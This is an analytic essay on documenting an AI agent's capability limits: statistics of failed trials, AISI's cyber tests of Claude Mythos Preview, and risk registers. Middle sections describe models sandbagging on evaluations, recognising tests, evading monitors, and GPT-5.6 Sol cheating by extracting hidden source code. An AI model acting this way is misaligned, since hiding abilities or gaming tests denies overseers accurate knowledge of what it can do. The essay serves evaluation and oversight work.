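Suppose all 20 failures were genuine. If the attempts are independent, an agent whose true success rate on tasks of this kind is *p* will fail *n* times in a row with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. An agent with a true rate of 5% would fail 20 times in a row with probability 0.95²⁰, or 36%, and one with a true rate of 10% would do so 12% of the time. The company's result is therefore quite compatible with rates above its stated limit.

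The one-sided 95% upper bound is the rate at which the observed run of failures would have only a 5% chance of happening. Setting (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05 gives

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*).

If a model fails all 20 attempts, the one-sided 95% upper limit on its success rate is 13.9%. The company's record gives 17% because it reports a two-sided interval, which allows only 2.5% for error at the upper end. The company could have written "fewer than 14%", but 20 attempts were too few to support a limit of 5%.

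Solving the same equation for *n* gives the number of failures needed to establish a given limit, which is log(0.05) / log(1 − limit), rounded up. *Practical Boundary Degeneracy and Reverse-Martingale Limits in Sequential Binary Models* (2026) uses this number as a stopping rule for rare events. For a limit of 5%, the number is 59. *R-BED* (2026), a framework for evaluating AI systems, gives 29 clean trials for a limit of 10%, 299 for 1% and 2,995 for 0.1%. The limit is roughly 3/*n*, an approximation statisticians call the rule of three.

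If a company plans 59 attempts and allows no successes, an agent with a true success rate of 1% passes only 55% of the time, even though it is within the 5% limit. If the company plans 93 attempts and allows one success, it still has 95% confidence in the limit, and the same agent passes 76% of the time. The company has to choose the plan beforehand. If it runs 59 attempts, sees one success and then extends the test to 93, an agent with a true rate of 5% would pass about 7.5% of the time instead of 5%.

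Spreadsheets often calculate the interval differently, as the observed rate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. With no successes, the estimated standard error is zero, so the formula gives an interval from 0% to 0%. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) shows that intervals calculated this way are unreliable for small tests and recommends Wilson or Bayesian intervals. The Wilson interval for the company's result runs from 0% to 16%.

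A low success rate may also give little protection against someone who can keep trying. At a rate of 1%, 100 attempts give a 63% chance of at least one success. A tester who sees 299 failures in a row can record a rate "below 1%" without ruling out an intruder who would probably succeed within 100 attempts. To keep the chance of a success within 100 attempts below 5%, the rate per attempt must be under about 0.051%, which takes 5,841 failures in a row to support.

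Public test sets are often too small to reliably detect rare failures. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) reviewed eight suites that test whether models produce harmful output, the largest of which had 2,100 prompts. A model that produces harmful output once in a thousand prompts would produce none on one 313-prompt suite 73% of the time.

### Repeated attempts at a few tasks

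The formula assumes that the attempts are independent and drawn from the tasks the entry covers. The company tried 20 tasks once each. If it had tried four tasks five times each, it would still have had 20 failures, but they could be much weaker evidence.

In the extreme case, an agent either always solves a given task or never does. If such an agent can solve 10% of all long tasks, it has a 12% chance of failing all 20 tasks in a test with 20 different tasks. With only four tasks, it has a 66% chance of failing them all, however often it repeats each one. The company then effectively has four observations, so the upper bound rises from 13.9% to 52.7%. Real agents fall between this case and full independence, so the company usually learns more from new tasks than from new attempts at old ones. Repeats are still useful for estimating how often the agent solves a particular task when it can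 try again.

Developers' published results of zero mix these kinds of count. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) examined one such result from each of several developers. OpenAI counted repeated runs of a single task. Anthropic counted tasks, making 30 attempts at each and treating one success as a pass. Google, in its Gemini report, allowed 5 to 30 attempts depending on the difficulty. Treating all these counts as independent trials in the formula would give bounds that aren't comparable or have no meaning. A "0%" reported alone is worse because it may be rounded and doesn't include the number of trials.

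### The two Mythos Preview results

In April 2026, AISI tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview on "The Last Ones", the simulated network attack that would take an expert about 20 hours. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, the model completed the attack in 3 of 10 attempts with up to 100 million tokens each. In May, AISI reported that a later checkpoint (saved version) of the same model had completed it in 6 of 10.

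The success rate doubled from 3 of 10 to 6 of 10, but with so few attempts, these counts alone are weak evidence of improvement. The exact 95% intervals are 7% to 65% for the older checkpoint and 26% to 88% for the newer one. If the two checkpoints were equally capable, the newer one would do at least this much better about 18% of the time.

Three successes in ten attempts contradict an entry that says the model cannot complete this attack, as long as the successes are genuine. Ten failures would not have confirmed the entry, because the upper bound on the success rate would still have been 26%. The intervals also apply only to this one simulated network, which had no active defenders, so AISI could not say whether the model would succeed against a well-defended system.

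AISI's other simulated network, "Cooling Tower", involves operational technology, the computers that control physical equipment. The April checkpoint failed to complete it, but got stuck on the ordinary IT sections, so AISI warned against concluding that the model cannot attack such equipment. AISI also expected performance to keep improving beyond 100 million tokens. The newer checkpoint then completed "Cooling Tower" in 3 of 10 attempts. An entry needs the exact version, because one that named only "Mythos Preview" would have been out of date within weeks.

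### Sandbagging and evaluation awareness

A model sandbags when it deliberately underperforms on a test of its abilities. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) distinguishes sandbagging from ordinary failure and from refusal for safety reasons. A refusal is usually visible in the transcript, but a sandbagged answer can look like a genuine mistake.

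A developer may train a model to sandbag in order to deceive a regulator, or a model may pick up the behaviour from its training. A model can also underperform by accident, because a developer who tries to remove a dangerous ability may only suppress it, and training that removes explicit refusals may leave hidden underperformance in place. Spontaneous sandbagging is harder to establish than planted sandbagging, although *What Lies Beyond Perception* (Mahran, 2026) cites 2024 experiments in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3 Opus appear to have underperformed to serve a goal they acquired in training.

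A model that sandbags only on tests has to recognise them, an ability called evaluation awareness. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) measured this ability in 12 models. They gave each model records of 413 test sessions and 333 sessions of real use, and asked which kind each record was. AUROC scores ranged from 0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5 to 0.89 for Claude Opus 4.6; guessing would score 0.5. In each closed-source family, the newest model scored highest.

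These scores measure what models can recognise when asked. Li and colleagues did not measure how often models consider the question unprompted, or what they then do. The scores also depend on the sessions and questions used. The identity of the model that wrote the real-use sessions explained 11.25% of the variation in the ratings, and questions that worked well for one model could work badly for another.

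There is less evidence that recognition changes behaviour. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) cites a study in which compliance rates differed by more than 1% for only five of 25 models, and another in which models that remarked on being tested behaved much as they otherwise would. It also cites a finding that models are more sensitive to safety tests than to capability tests. These results are mildly reassuring for someone documenting a model's limits, though a model that conceals an ability well would also show little change.

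Reading transcripts for such remarks catches only some cases. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) found very few remarks in its tests and treats the count as a lower bound. Such remarks are common in other settings. Li and colleagues report that the rate for Claude Sonnet 4.5 rose from 20% to 80% during training. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that an outside evaluator declined to issue an alignment assessment of a frontier model because the model so often said it was being tested.

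### Experiments on catching a model that holds back

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a contest that AISI, the research organisation FAR.AI and Anthropic ran to see whether skilled testers could find sandbagging models. A red team prepared five models, all fine-tuned from Llama 3.3 70B. Two underperformed on some tests unless the prompt contained a password, and the other three did not. The red team could also give any model distracting habits, such as overusing double negatives. A blue team then had to say which models were sandbagging.

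The blue team spent 160 person-hours reading transcripts, trying prompts and examining the models' internal activity. It classified one of the five models correctly, missing one sandbagger and accusing all three innocent models. With another 80 person-hours and permission to train the models, it got two right, one fewer than it would have by calling every model innocent.

Removing the underperformance was much easier than detecting it. Training on one correct demonstration of a test task restored full performance in every sandbagging model. The same training sometimes raised the scores of models that weren't sandbagging, so a higher score didn't prove sandbagging. Training on different tasks, or training against refusals, did not work.

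The distinction between detecting sandbagging and removing it matters less for an operating envelope than for an investigation. If one demonstration raises the score from 10% to 60%, the higher figure belongs in the record whether or not the model was sandbagging. Whether it was sandbagging matters mainly for its other entries, since a model that held back on one test may have done so on others. Taylor and colleagues recommend this kind of training as a short-term precaution. They used only ten models, two games and one blue team, and they warn that models with planted passwords may be easier to unlock than models that hold back for reasons of their own.

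Another method adds small random changes to a model's weights. An ordinary model tends to get worse, but a sandbagging model may improve, probably because the changes disrupt whatever suppresses its performance before they damage the ability itself. Tice and colleagues tested this in *Noise Injection Reveals Hidden Capabilities of Sandbagging Language Models* (2024). In 61% to 100% of trials, depending on the model, a single random change improved the sandbagging version more than any improvement they had seen in the same model when it was not sandbagging. Mahran adds that the improvement was significant in all 17 model-benchmark pairings when the models were instructed to underperform. The method requires access to the weights, and may work less well on hard tasks if the ability is as fragile as the suppression.

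Some checks need no access to the weights. On a multiple-choice test with four options, random guessing should score about 25%. A score of 14 or less out of 100 would happen by luck only about 0.5% of the time, so it suggests that the model knows the answers and is avoiding them. *Below-Chance Blindness* (2026) took this idea from neuropsychology, where it is used to detect faked impairment. It didn't work on the small models tested because, when told to underperform, they favoured particular answer positions instead of avoiding the correct answer. *Option-Order Randomisation Reveals a Distributional Position Attractor in Prompted Sandbagging* (2026) proposes looking for that pattern, but notes that a sophisticated model could imitate both an honest model's accuracy and its spread of answers.

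Testers can also have a second model, the monitor, read the first one's reasoning. Mahran cites experiments by Li, Phuong and Siegel (2025) in which models were told to sandbag. Among the attempts that lowered the score, the monitor missed 2–6% when the models hadn't been told about it and 16–36% when they had.

### When cheating replaces an honest attempt

A model can also spoil a test by cheating. In June, METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks of varying length to estimate its 50% time horizon, the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, that the model completes half the time. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated at a higher rate than any public model METR had evaluated with the same scaffold. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

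METR calculated the time horizon in three ways.

| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Beyond the suite's reliable range |

Each of these choices can bias the result. A model that cheats may have been able to do the task honestly, so counting the attempt as a failure can understate its ability. Counting it as a success credits the model with work it didn't do. Discarding the attempt can overstate the model's ability, because the model may cheat mostly on tasks it can't solve. In this case, discarding also left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that mattered most. The resulting interval extends up to 11,400 hours, which is more than five years of full-time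 work.

METR doesn't consider any of the three figures robust. It still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol could not fully automate AI research, because OpenAI's other benchmark results and the long-term trend suggested that the model was not far beyond the state of the art. This conclusion therefore depends more on background evidence than on the test. METR also discloses that OpenAI had to approve the post, though it says the review changed none of its conclusions.

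The same problem would affect the coding agent's 20 failures. If the engineers had marked four cheating attempts as failures, only 16 genuine failures would remain and the upper bound would rise from 13.9% to 17.1%. The company should close the loophole and rerun those four tasks. It should also read the transcripts of the cheating attempts, since an agent that can extract hidden source code may have a security ability missing from its record.

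### The argument that behaviour cannot prove inability

More attempts and honest grading make a failed test more informative. Some researchers argue that no amount of either would be enough. Their argument can be set out in four steps:

1. A behavioural test gives the tester only the model's replies under the conditions she tried.
2. For any set of failed replies, a model that has the ability could have given the same ones.
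3. If two models would give the same replies, those replies can't tell her which one she has.
4. Failed replies alone therefore can't prove that a model lacks an ability.

Step 1 is close to a definition, and step 3 is hard to dispute. Most of the disagreement is about step 2, which has two separate defences.

Barnett and Thiergart argue that a model may fail a test because it lacked the right help. Testers have no principled way to know whether they have drawn out a model's best performance. The model might succeed with a better scaffold, further training or a new way of using it, as GPT-4 Turbo did. A model that narrowly fails every part of a task might also learn the missing skills from material in the prompt.

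Mahran relies on concealment to argue mathematically that better help wouldn't necessarily solve the problem. He describes a model by the inputs it can tell apart. A model that can tell apart everything a weaker model can is able, in principle, to give exactly the weaker model's replies by ignoring the extra distinctions. An evaluator who sees only behaviour then can't distinguish the two, however skilled she is.

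In one example, a model receives one of 20 worked solutions to a problem and must send back a solution that the judge can't distinguish from the original. Each solution has a final answer from 0 to 9 and either valid or flawed reasoning. One model reads both the reasoning and the answer, while a weaker model reads only the answer. The judge checks only the final answer, so she sees no difference if both models always reply with valid reasoning and the original's final answer. If a better judge also reads the reasoning, both models fail on every flawed solution, but she still can't tell which model could have done better.

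The theorem shows that such imitation is possible, and Mahran claims no more than that. The stronger model must also know how the weaker one behaves and be able to imitate it. The red team in the auditing game came close to this by training models on a weaker model's outputs, and the blue team failed to catch them by reading transcripts. That took deliberate work by skilled people with access to the weights, so it doesn't show that an ordinary model would do it unprompted.

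Models that can't perceive a difference the task depends on are an exception. If two inputs look identical to a model but need different answers, it must get at least one wrong. Suppose a document system deletes everything after page ten before the model sees the document, and the model can't get the later pages any other way. The model then can't report what page twelve contains. But the tester knows this from how the system works, and the model's failures on page twelve only confirm it.

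Step 4 is therefore sound if "prove" means excluding every other possibility. People who set safeguards usually need something weaker, namely that the ability is unlikely. Suppose a tester starts with a 30% probability that the model has an ability. If it does, she thinks her test has a 10% chance of missing it. After a failure, the probability falls to

(0.3 × 0.1) / (0.3 × 0.1 + 0.7) = 4%.

If her test would miss the ability half the time, the probability falls only to 18%. The strength of a failed test as evidence depends almost entirely on the chance of a miss, which the failure itself doesn't reveal. Barnett and Thiergart go further than step 4 and say that failed tests do not provide strong evidence of inability. This is right when nobody can justify an estimate of that chance, but too strong when testers have good reasons to think it is low.

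They also concede that testing can in principle be good enough to assess misuse by humans, if the testers have better access and more skill than the attackers. The testers then need to draw out only the abilities that those attackers could. This doesn't apply to a model acting on its own, which might use abilities that no human tester found.

### Easier tasks, training and internals

The usual replies to the argument try to reduce the chance of a miss with other evidence.

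If the coding agent fails nearly all one-hour jobs as well as eight-hour jobs of the same kind, a small improvement in its prompt is unlikely to let it complete the eight-hour ones. One-hour jobs also cost less, so the company can run hundreds of them. Failure on the short jobs is good evidence if the long jobs require the same skills, but they don't always. AISI notes that AI struggles with some tasks that people do quickly, yet easily completes others that people find hard. Barnett and Thiergart add that a dangerous ability may appear at the same time as its supposed precursor, or soon after, leaving no warning period. A sandbagging model could also fail the easier tasks. The evidence is strongest when the model fails by a wide margin at something the dangerous task requires.

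Training can test for sandbagging more directly. If testers train a model on good demonstrations and it still fails new tasks of the same kind, simple suppression is a much less likely explanation. The auditing game and the earlier experiments with planted passwords support this. But the method works only where someone can supply correct examples, and Barnett and Thiergart point out that nobody has demonstrations of an attack that no human has discovered.

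A developer may also know what the training data left out. METR's August template for safety frameworks suggests filtering out hazardous chemical and biological material to help keep a model below a threshold. It also notes that users might restore much of the ability by putting documents in the prompt or training the model further. An entry that relies on filtering should therefore state whether testers gave the model the filtered material.

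Testers can inspect a model's internals for evidence that doesn't depend on its replies. In the auditing game, a probe (a small program that reads a model's internal activity) detected deception in one sandbagging model across many tasks. It also raised false alarms, some because of the double negatives. The study of attention heads, the parts of a model that relate pieces of text to one another, found consistent differences between honest and sandbagging conditions across several architectures.

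These results are more useful for finding concealment than for proving inability. Mahran points out that if a probe gives different readings for two inputs, the model represents them differently, but if the readings are the same, either the model treats the inputs alike or the probe has lost the difference. Identical readings therefore prove there is no difference only if the probe loses no information, which no one can currently guarantee for a large model. Even a perfect test for sandbagging would not show whether a better scaffold could help an honest model succeed.

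Together, the replies can still make a strong case that a model lacks an ability. It probably does if it fails easier tasks by a wide margin, fails after training on good examples, and shows no internal sign of concealment. The software company has none of this evidence for its 5% limit.

### Setting the safety margin

A safety margin is the gap an organisation keeps between a measured ability and the level at which it requires stronger safeguards. METR's August template lists what the margin should cover, including improvements after the test, abilities the testers failed to draw out, and the chance that someone gets around the safeguards. It suggests using past cases to estimate how much testers tend to miss.

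In the template's example threshold, a model reaches the cyber tier when it can solve, half the time, challenges that would take a median human expert eight hours. Suppose a developer measures a 50% time horizon of two hours, with a confidence interval that extends up to three. If better scaffolds and larger budgets later doubled the horizon of the developer's earlier models, doubling the upper end gives six hours, and the model stays below the threshold. If earlier gains were threefold, the result would be nine hours, and the developer should treat the model as having reached the tier.

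The allowance has to reflect how the test was run. AISI limits models to 2.5 million tokens per task to keep its cyber horizons comparable over time, and it says that this understates what they can do. In May, AISI reported that without the limit, success rates were too high to calculate a horizon. A developer that tests with a small token budget might therefore need to allow for much more than a doubling. For example, if a larger budget would multiply the horizon by five, the three-hour model would reach 15 hours. The developer can reduce the allowance by running the larger test, which is often a better use of money than arguing about the right multiplier.

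### When to assume the ability

Sometimes the plausible range for the model's ability still spans the threshold after all the testing the developer has time for. The developer then has to risk either leaving out safeguards the model needs or adding safeguards it doesn't need. Let *q* be the probability that the model has the ability, *H* the expected harm if it has the ability and the developer leaves out the safeguards, and *C* the cost of the safeguards. If the safeguards prevent most of the harm, the developer should assume the model has the ability when *q* × *H* is greater than *C*.

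If safeguards cost $1 million and would prevent an expected $50 million in harm from a model that has the ability, they are worth adding when the probability that it does is above 2%. The tester whose failed test left a 4% probability should therefore assume that the model has the ability, even though she thinks it very likely doesn't. The figures for severe harms are usually guesses, and an average can obscure a small chance of disaster. *R-BED* states that a small expected value never makes a prohibited or irreversible harm acceptable. For those harms, the developer should decide before seeing the results what maximum probability it will tolerate.

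Developers already make such precautionary classifications. METR's August template cites Claude Opus 4, ChatGPT Agent and Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, whose developers decided the models might have reached their thresholds for biological risk and applied the corresponding safeguards. Under the template, a new model with similar benchmark results also counts as having reached the tier, unless better evidence, such as a laboratory study of how much the model helps people, indicates otherwise.

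OpenAI did the same for cybersecurity in 2026. It treated GPT-5.3-Codex as "High", the second-highest level in its framework, as a precaution (*GPT-5.3-Codex System Card*, February 2026). In August it said it could not rule out the highest level, "Critical", for GPT-6 Astra. On 1 September it classified Astra as its first model at that level (*Path to Astra*, September 2026). The August statement did not settle whether Astra had Critical-level abilities, but it gave OpenAI a reason to strengthen its controls before it knew.

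A developer can rely on a limit if the model tests far enough below the threshold, even though no test can completely rule out an ability. For example, a model that solves almost no one-hour security tasks, even with a large budget and after training on good examples, is far enough below an eight-hour threshold. A model whose upper estimate is six hours before any allowance for better scaffolds is too close, and its developer should assume it has the ability until a better test shows otherwise. Without this margin, a cautious developer would have to assume that every model has every ability. Every model would then need every safeguard, and the classification would no longer distinguish dangerous models from harmless ones.

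## How to record both questions in a risk register

A developer who assumes a model has an ability until a better test shows otherwise must make sure somebody runs that test. Most organisations track such duties in a risk register, a list of risks, each with an owner, a current assessment, indicators, a response and a review date. The register is mainly for people who did not make the original decision. A new head of security at the software company should be able to learn from it which limits the company relies on, how good the evidence for them is, and who has to act when something changes.

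The coding agent needs two entries in the register, one for performance inside the envelope and one for envelope fit, meaning whether the documented envelope matches the agent's real capabilities. Everyday work produces evidence about performance, but evidence about fit comes mostly from deliberate tests, which take more effort. Engineers respond to a drop in performance by repairing the prompt or the scaffold. If the fit is wrong, the company has to change the record and the safeguards that relied on it, even if the agent is working perfectly.

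A single entry can hide a failure of fit. Suppose the company tracked one success rate for all the agent's work. In September the agent completed 460 of 500 routine jobs and failed all 20 long jobs in the first test, for a combined rate of 88.5%. If it had completed three of the long jobs, the rate would have been 89.0%. Those three successes would undermine the overnight safeguard, but the chart would have shown only a small improvement.

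### The two rows

The table prints the two rows side by side. The dates, owners and routine-job counts are invented.

| Field | Performance inside the envelope | Envelope fit |
|---|---|---|
| Risk | The agent makes too many mistakes on routine jobs | The agent can do more than the record says, so the safeguards are too weak |
| Owner | Head of engineering | Head of security |
| Evidence | 460 of 500 routine jobs passed review in September | 0 of 20 long jobs at 2 million tokens; 3 of 20 at 20 million with a better scaffold |
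| Assessment | 92%, against a floor of 90% | The limit of "fewer than 5%" is unsupported; success was still rising at 20 million tokens |
| What relies on it | Engineers only skim routine changes | Unattended overnight runs, with one review each morning |
| Indicator | Monthly success rate | Five indicators, listed below |
| Response | Below 90%, repair the scaffold or stop using the agent for the worst type of job | Replace the limit, or use safeguards that don't need it |
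| Interim restriction | None | From 5 October, the agent works on a separate copy of the code and can't merge its changes; at most 20 million tokens a night |
| Next date | Review on 2 November | Retest by 13 November, on 40 new long jobs at 20 and 40 million tokens |

The result in the performance row is less certain than it looks. The 95% confidence interval for 460 successes in 500 runs is about 89% to 94%, so the true rate could be slightly below the floor. Data from more routine jobs will settle this within a month or two, without a separate test.

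The entry in the fit row is "unsupported" rather than "false" because the three successes came from a different setup, and the original 20 failures were too few to support the limit. If a register allowed only "true" and "false", the owner would have to choose one without enough evidence for either.

The interim restriction works whether or not the agent can finish long jobs. An engineer has to approve each change before it reaches the company's product, and the nightly cap stops ten jobs from adding up to 200 million tokens. The company loses some speed, but the agent can still work at night.

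Finding 40 long jobs for the retest that nobody has used for tuning will take more effort than running them. The computation would cost around $480 at the rate AISI reported for its cyber tasks, about $10 for 50 million tokens. If the agent completes 6 of the 40 jobs at 20 million tokens, the plausible range for its success rate narrows from 3–38% to about 6–30%. The runs at 40 million tokens show how much the agent would gain if someone raised the cap. Because the agent has already succeeded three times, the company probably won't be able to restore the 5% limit for the new setup. The retest is more likely to help it decide how much review the finished jobs need.

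The owners are different people because their interests differ. The head of engineering wants the agent to finish long jobs overnight, so three successes are good news to her. The head of security has to be able to stop the overnight runs without the head of engineering's agreement. A small company may have nobody to spare for this, but it can at least give the fit row to someone whose targets don't depend on the agent's output.

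### Indicators of envelope fit

A key risk indicator is a measured quantity with a preset threshold at which the company must take a named action. For performance, the obvious indicator is the success rate. Fit has no single indicator because nobody can count the abilities missing from a record, but the company can measure the conditions under which the record is likely to be wrong.

| Indicator | Preset value | Action | On 5 October |
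|---|---|---|---|
| Days since the last elicitation test of this version | 90 | Retest within two weeks | 3 |
| Tokens permitted per night, divided by the most tested in one attempt | Above 1 | Lower the cap or test at the higher figure | 10 before the restriction, 1 after |
| Unexplained successes | 1 where the record says "cannot" or has no entry; 5 in 30 long jobs a month | Read the transcripts and reopen the entry | 3 in testing; no count yet from use |
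| Tool combinations in use that nobody has tested | 1 | Test the combination or switch it off | 2 |
| Limits that a safeguard relies on without enough evidence | 1 | Restrict whatever relies on the limit | 1 |

The age of the last test is the easiest to manipulate, since an engineer can reset it in an afternoon. The company should count a test only if it used at least the budget and scaffold that engineers may use, and if someone read the transcripts of the failures.

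With the second indicator, the company would have had a warning before its second test. The engineers had tested the agent with 2 million tokens per attempt, while the settings file allowed 20 million. The ratio was therefore at least ten, and higher if the agent could continue work from one job in the next.

An unexplained success is one that wouldn't be expected from the record. If the agent is recorded as unable to do the task, a single success matters. If its recorded success rate is up to 5%, an occasional success is consistent with the record, and the preset value has to allow for that. Suppose the agent attempts 30 long jobs a month. If its true success rate is exactly 5%, it will succeed five or more times in fewer than 2% of months. If the true rate is 15%, it will do so in about 48% of months. The indicator would therefore often take two months to detect a threefold error, which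 is one reason the company can't rely on ordinary use instead of testing.

The engineers can't test every combination of tools, but the agent's logs show which ones it has used. In this example it has used nine, and the engineers have tested seven.

Some risk managers pair each risk indicator with a key control indicator, which measures whether a safeguard is working. When the risk indicator reaches a preset value, the control indicator must meet its own. For example, the company could require that once the agent finishes five long jobs in a month, reviewers must be able to find at least 18 of 20 faults that a colleague has planted in such jobs. Without the control indicator, the company would know that the reviewers had more work but not whether they were still finding faults reliably.

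The five indicators show the owner when to look again and where the record is weakest. All five can still stay below their preset values while the agent has an important ability that nobody has thought of.

### Recording what nobody knows

In many registers, a risk's score is its likelihood multiplied by its impact, each rated from 1 to 5. Suppose nobody has tested whether the coding agent can find security flaws in the company's software. The impact would be a 5. The likelihood can't be left blank, so someone enters a 2, for "unlikely", and the risk scores 10 out of 25. A later reader will assume the 2 is based on evidence, but the score could be anything from 5 to 25.

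The owner should write "unknown" in that box, along with what anyone has tried. The company can still weigh the cost of a safeguard against the expected harm by working out how high the probability would have to be to justify the safeguard. If keeping the agent away from the payment code until the retest costs $10,000 in lost work, and an agent with the ability would cause an expected $100,000 of harm before then, the restriction is worth its cost when the probability that the agent has the ability is above 10%. To decide, the owner only has to ask whether anyone can defend a figure below 10%, which nobody can do without tests.

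*Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) proposes a more systematic way to record ignorance, called a residual-incomprehension register. The decision-maker lists the parts of the safety argument that she doesn't fully understand. For each part, she answers two separate questions: how well does she understand it (not at all, its role only, partially or fully), and does her decision depend on understanding it?

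If the gap doesn't affect the decision, it is "felicitous ignorance", and she records it and moves on. If it does, she has to close the gap, show that she has good grounds to trust someone else's understanding, or not make the decision. She never has to give a probability. The software company could adapt this idea to its fit row.

| What the owner doesn't know | Her grasp | Does the decision depend on it? | What follows |
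|---|---|---|---|
| How the developer trained the model | Its role only | No, only the agent's measured abilities matter | Record it; no action |
| Whether the agent can find security flaws in the company's software | Not at all | Yes, it can read the code | Test by 13 November; no access to the payment code until then |
| Whether reviewers notice faults in a finished ten-hour job | Partially | Yes | Plant faults and count how many they find |
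| What the agent can do with 200 million tokens | Not at all | No, while the nightly cap holds | Reopen if anyone wants to raise the cap |

The original register covers a decision-maker's understanding rather than a model's abilities. The engineers may know exactly how the agent failed its first 20 jobs while the head of security has only seen the total. She would have to explain in the register why she trusts their reading of the transcripts. Barrett and colleagues call this "warranted deference" and don't settle how far it can extend. A chief executive may rely on a technical director, who relies on a head of research, who relies on the engineers, and it isn't clear what would justify the whole chain.

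They tried the method over 12 weeks with a team of four, supported by a research lead and the method's developer. The team imagined a robotics company deciding whether to use a coding agent based on Google's Gemini 2.5, played the roles of safety expert and decision-maker, and wrote a safety case. Each member then filled in a register for one part of the decision. Three registers had ten entries in total, and the fourth had none. Seven of the entries recorded gaps that the decision depended on. In one of these, a team member wrote that they did not understand at all how the safety case's probability of 1 in 10,000 had been derived, whereas an ordinary register would have included only the number.

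Barrett and colleagues report that filling in these documents made team members admit to gaps in their understanding of a case they had helped to write. The team also devised tests of understanding, but nobody ran them. In one, an expert would plant an error in the safety case and see whether the decision-maker found it. In another, the expert would change one fact and ask her to predict which claims would weaken. The trial also had no real company, no real measurements of the safeguards and no comparison with an ordinary register. The trial shows that people can fill in such a register and find it useful, but not that they then make better decisions.

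### What existing guidance requires

None of the main risk-management documents calls for a row named "envelope fit". The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice comes closest to requiring one, but only for developers who sign its safety chapter and only for the most serious risks.

NIST's voluntary *AI Risk Management Framework* (2023) contains most of the right ideas. It recommends that organisations document a system's knowledge limits and how people will use and oversee its output (Map 2.2), and that they regularly identify and track existing, unanticipated and emergent risks (Measure 3.1). It also recommends that they document the risks they can't or won't measure, which supports writing "unknown" in the likelihood box. But an organisation could satisfy Map 2.2 with a paragraph on what its model does badly, without testing whether the model can do more than documented.

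ISO/IEC 23894, an international standard that gives guidance on managing AI risks, follows the general process of ISO's main risk-management standard: set the scope, then identify, analyse, evaluate and treat risks, while recording and reviewing throughout. A register with two rows fits easily into this process, but no step calls for the second row. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) observes that this standard and its companion, ISO/IEC 42001, mainly address narrow AI systems, which have a defined use. It argues that risk managers for general-purpose systems have to look beyond intended uses, and finds that most organisations don't systematically list the ways people could misuse their systems. The review covers every stage from planning to mitigation but leaves out recording and monitoring to keep its scope manageable, so it offers no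 model for the register.

Banks have long kept inventories of the statistical models they use to price loans or detect fraud. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), issued with two other US supervisors, replaced guidance from 2011. It makes nearly the same distinction as the two rows: a sound model with accurate outputs can still carry high risk if a bank misapplies it. A bank that extends a model to a new use should consider further analysis and review its controls. If a bank has to use a model before validation is complete, the guidance suggests telling users about the limitations and restricting use, much like the interim restriction in the fit row.

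The guidance also advises banks to look at risks together, because several models may rely on the same assumption. Stated limits can share an assumption too. If the software company tested ten limits with the same poor scaffold, all ten may be wrong for the same reason, so the register should record which scaffold was used to test each limit.

However, a footnote in the Federal Reserve guidance excludes generative and agentic AI because they are too new and changing too fast, and leaves banks to work out suitable controls. The guidance isn't binding even for the models it covers. OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), a bulletin from one of the other two supervisors, says the agencies plan to ask for information on how banks use such AI. For now, a bank that bought the coding agent could choose to apply the guidance's principles but wouldn't be required to.

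Under Measure 4.1 of the EU Code's safety chapter, a signatory defines tiers for each systemic risk in terms of a model's capabilities, and may add other measures such as propensities. The tiers must be measurable, and the model must not have reached at least one of them, which gives the signatory a stated limit to defend. A signatory may use other criteria if tiers don't suit a particular risk. The signatory must also keep a safety margin that allows for weak elicitation and for improvements after the test.

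The Code requires signatories to include open-ended testing in their model evaluations, to find unexpected behaviour, capability boundaries and emergent properties. Together with the Code's rules on elicitation, this amounts to checking whether a model's capabilities match its documented operating envelope for risks such as biological weapons or loss of control. These requirements don't cover an agent that finishes more long coding jobs than its owner expected, unless that ability bears on one of those risks.

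### What developers' frameworks commit them to

In December 2025, the research organisation SaferAI published *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), which assesses the safety frameworks of twelve AI developers. It uses 65 weighted criteria derived from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The researchers scored each framework from 0% to 100% on each criterion, giving less credit for "may consider" than for "will". One researcher first scored three of the four areas and another scored the fourth, and two more then checked all the scores for consistency.

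Overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. A company that adopted the best provision from any of the twelve companies for each criterion would score 51%. The table shows the results most relevant to a risk register.

| Criterion | Highest score | Low scores |
|---|---|---|
| Thresholds for risk indicators, in words | Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta, 50% | – |
| Thresholds for risk indicators, in numbers | – | 8 of 12 at 10% or below |
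| Measurable targets for safeguards against misuse | No company above 10% | All 12 |
| A process for finding unknown risks | No company above 10% | All 12 |
| Internal audit | Microsoft, 50% | 7 of 12 at 0% |
| Executive risk officer | Anthropic, 75% | 9 of 12 at 0% |

The assessment reports in two places that seven companies scored zero for internal audit and in another that nine did, but the passage that says nine names only seven and gives the other five higher scores. OpenAI received some credit for a numerical indicator, which was a generational improvement in a model in one-fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. A typical weaker threshold was "meaningful uplift", which can't be plotted in a register because "meaningful" is undefined.

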